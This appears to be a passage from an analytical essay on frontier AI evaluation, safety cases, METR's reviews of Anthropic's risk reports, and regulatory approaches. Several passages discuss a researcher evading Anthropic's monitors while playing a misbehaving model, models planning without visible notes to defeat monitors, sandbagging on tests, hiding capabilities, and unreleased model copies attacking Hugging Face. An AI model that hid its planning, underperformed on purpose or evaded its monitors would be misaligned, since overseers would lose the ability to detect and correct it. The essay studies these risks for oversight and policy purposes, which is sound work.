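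*Elicitation* is the easiest of the five to support by spending more, and a success rate that stays near zero as the budget grows is good evidence for it. Evaluators of frontier models often don't get that result. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. That judgment may well be right, but it extrapolates from earlier models, and a test that can't set an upper limit is a poor way to detect a model that has jumped ahead of the trend.

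*The third premise* rests on fine-tuning and on the fact that no frontier model is known to have hidden a dangerous capability without being prompted to. Given the auditing game, that fact is only weakly reassuring.

*The fourth premise* is partly a decision about how much harm to accept, which testing can't settle. It also depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. If ten people a year attempt the attack, the model adds one successful attack every ten years. If 1,000 people attempt it, as they might with a common kind of cyberattack, the same uplift adds ten a year. A model can also fall just below several thresholds at once, and an attacker may need a little help with each of those capabilities.

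The last premise weakens with time, so a developer has to keep retesting. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further and finds regular assessment of a whole company more promising than assessment of one model at its release. The attack on Hugging Face supports that view, because copies of an unreleased model carried out most of it.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. If any premise is false, the test result no longer gives a reason to think that the model won't do great harm, although most models that passed a faulty test still wouldn't.

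### Writing the assumptions down

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators require developers to state and justify such assumptions. Their main examples are that the threat models are comprehensive, that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. A developer that relies on early warnings must also justify assuming that a dangerous capability has precursors, that the tests would detect them, and that enough time or computation separates the precursors from the danger for the developer to react.

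Barnett and Thiergart want development to halt if the tests reveal unacceptable danger *or* if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions. They also think that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so the rule, applied strictly, would have stopped much of frontier development in 2024. A critic can reply that a gap in an argument isn't evidence of danger, and that the models of 2024 did not cause catastrophes. That reply was more convincing when companies could still say with some confidence what their models were unable to do. But requiring developers to state their assumptions would be useful even to a regulator who would never order a halt, because a statement like "we assume attackers will spend less than $10,000" is more informative than a score.

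A safety case systematically sets out the argument that a model is safe enough to release. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. An AI developer starts with a top claim, such as "releasing this model does not unacceptably raise the risk of cyberattacks", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. A reviewer who doubts that the tests elicited the model's full capabilities can then check how much of the conclusion depends on that assumption.

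*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was probably the first developer document of this kind. It says the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe is "very low, but not fully negligible". A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, says the conclusion is unsurprising but the precedent is important, because no developer had made "something like a safety case" before.

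Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that harm from such misalignment would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The claims are used as headings, so a reader can see without reading all 186 pages that the safeguards offer limited reassurance if Claim 3 is wrong. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

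As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes, Anthropic formalised its argument about misalignment much more than its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons, so the arguments are less explicit for the subjects with the longest history of capability thresholds. The claims also use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" where an engineer would want a failure rate. Nobody has those failure rates, and inventing them would be worse, but there is no rule that a reviewer could check for combining eight verbal probabilities into an overall "low".

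### METR's two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples included only in the internal version of the report made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

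The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and tested no models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The criticism is more telling because a reviewer whose work could be vetoed might be expected to be polite.

So a company and its critic agreed on "low" for different reasons. Good monitoring might remain effective for years, but limited capability is temporary. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. If the risk is low because models lack a capability, the developer has to find another way to keep it low before they gain that capability, and nobody can say exactly when that will be.

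Monitoring is the obvious replacement for the argument from inability, but it also depends on what models cannot do. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models have to do much of their planning in writing. A model that could plan the same thing without writing it down would defeat the monitors, so the argument from safeguards would fail at about the same time as the argument from inability.

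METR had much more access for its second review, which covered automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. It is awkward, though, that the developer and a well-informed reviewer could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. The blog post on the August report adds that models had become too capable for Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area.

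### Limits on training instead of release

If tests at release come too late for risks that arise inside a company before release, companies could limit how fast they train more capable models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some agreed milestone.

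A major advantage of loss is that it can still measure progress after models can answer a benchmark's hardest questions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published the company's own loss curve in reply, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

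The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks for rewards. These are figures for OpenAI models from Kaplan's paper, as reported by 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and by Lorica. The last column is a composite capability score:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
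| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

The second is that a company could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. The third is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

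Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measurements could also support Amodei's proposal that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using its frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI.

These additions measure something closer to the danger than loss does, but they reintroduce problems that loss avoids. A model might underperform on a test of evading monitors, and a score for finished models needs new hard tasks every few months. The third measure may be more robust because it concerns work in a real company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports the share of the company's research that AI performs, and describes plans for embedded outsiders to check such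 figures. Lorica thinks this share and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

### Three views of what regulation should do

Hardly anyone disputes what to do when a test clearly reveals a serious danger. People disagree about what to do when the results are inconclusive, which is more common, and about who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

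Supporters of using evaluations as a gate argue that the law should bar release until the developer has shown that the danger is absent or contained, as it does for medicines and airliners. The tests don't need to be perfect. Poor evidence would delay release, which would give the developer, who has the money and the model, a strong reason to improve it. Supporters can also argue that voluntary gates seem unlikely to last at other companies if one didn't last at Anthropic, which was unusually serious about safety. Anthropic bound itself to pause, but less than three years later it replaced that commitment with a more flexible one while its competitors were pressing ahead.

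The main objection to releasing a model only once evaluations rule out dangerous capabilities is the harm done by delay. Two leading developers have already reported that they can't rule out such capabilities, so this rule would now stop most new frontier models, including ones that defenders need to find security flaws before attackers do. A rule that also allowed release with good safeguards would avoid this problem, but someone would have to judge the safeguards. Developers will also train towards whatever threshold either rule sets.

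A developer or regulator can treat capability tests as one input among several, weighing them together with alignment tests, monitoring, security and what happened with earlier models. These kinds of evidence fail for different reasons, so a mistake in one need not make the whole judgement wrong. For GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the alignment tests counted against the model on grounds that no capability threshold covers. METR's reviews also weighed several kinds of evidence, and a reviewer could hardly have reached the conclusion "low, but mainly because of limited capabilities" just by comparing scores with a threshold.

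The drawback of this view is that no particular result forces a developer to do anything. A company under commercial pressure can always find another consideration that favors release, and each decision may look reasonable. Developers could reduce this risk by stating in advance which findings would change their minds, as the EU Code in part requires. A regulator could then hold them to those statements, which would make this view more like the first.

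*Regulating conduct, safeguards or liability.* On the third view, the law should stop relying on tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, because they fail to do so. An inspector can check whether a company isolates its experiments, monitors its agents, protects its weights and reports incidents without knowing what the model can do. Such rules also apply before release, which is when the break-in at Hugging Face happened, so making release conditional on test results would not have prevented it.

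Liability gives developers a reason to be careful where nobody knows which rule to write. A developer usually knows more about its model than any regulator does, and if it has to pay for the harm the model causes, it will want good tests. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for punitive damages in cases of smaller, related harm, so that companies pay something for the risk of a catastrophe too large for any court to compensate.

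Rules on conduct still need capability evaluations. How strictly a company should isolate a model depends on what the model could do if it got out, and OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra because of a test. Liability works worst for the dangers that prompted this testing. A company that contributed to a pandemic could not pay for the damage, and the victims would have trouble proving that the model, rather than a textbook, had made the difference.
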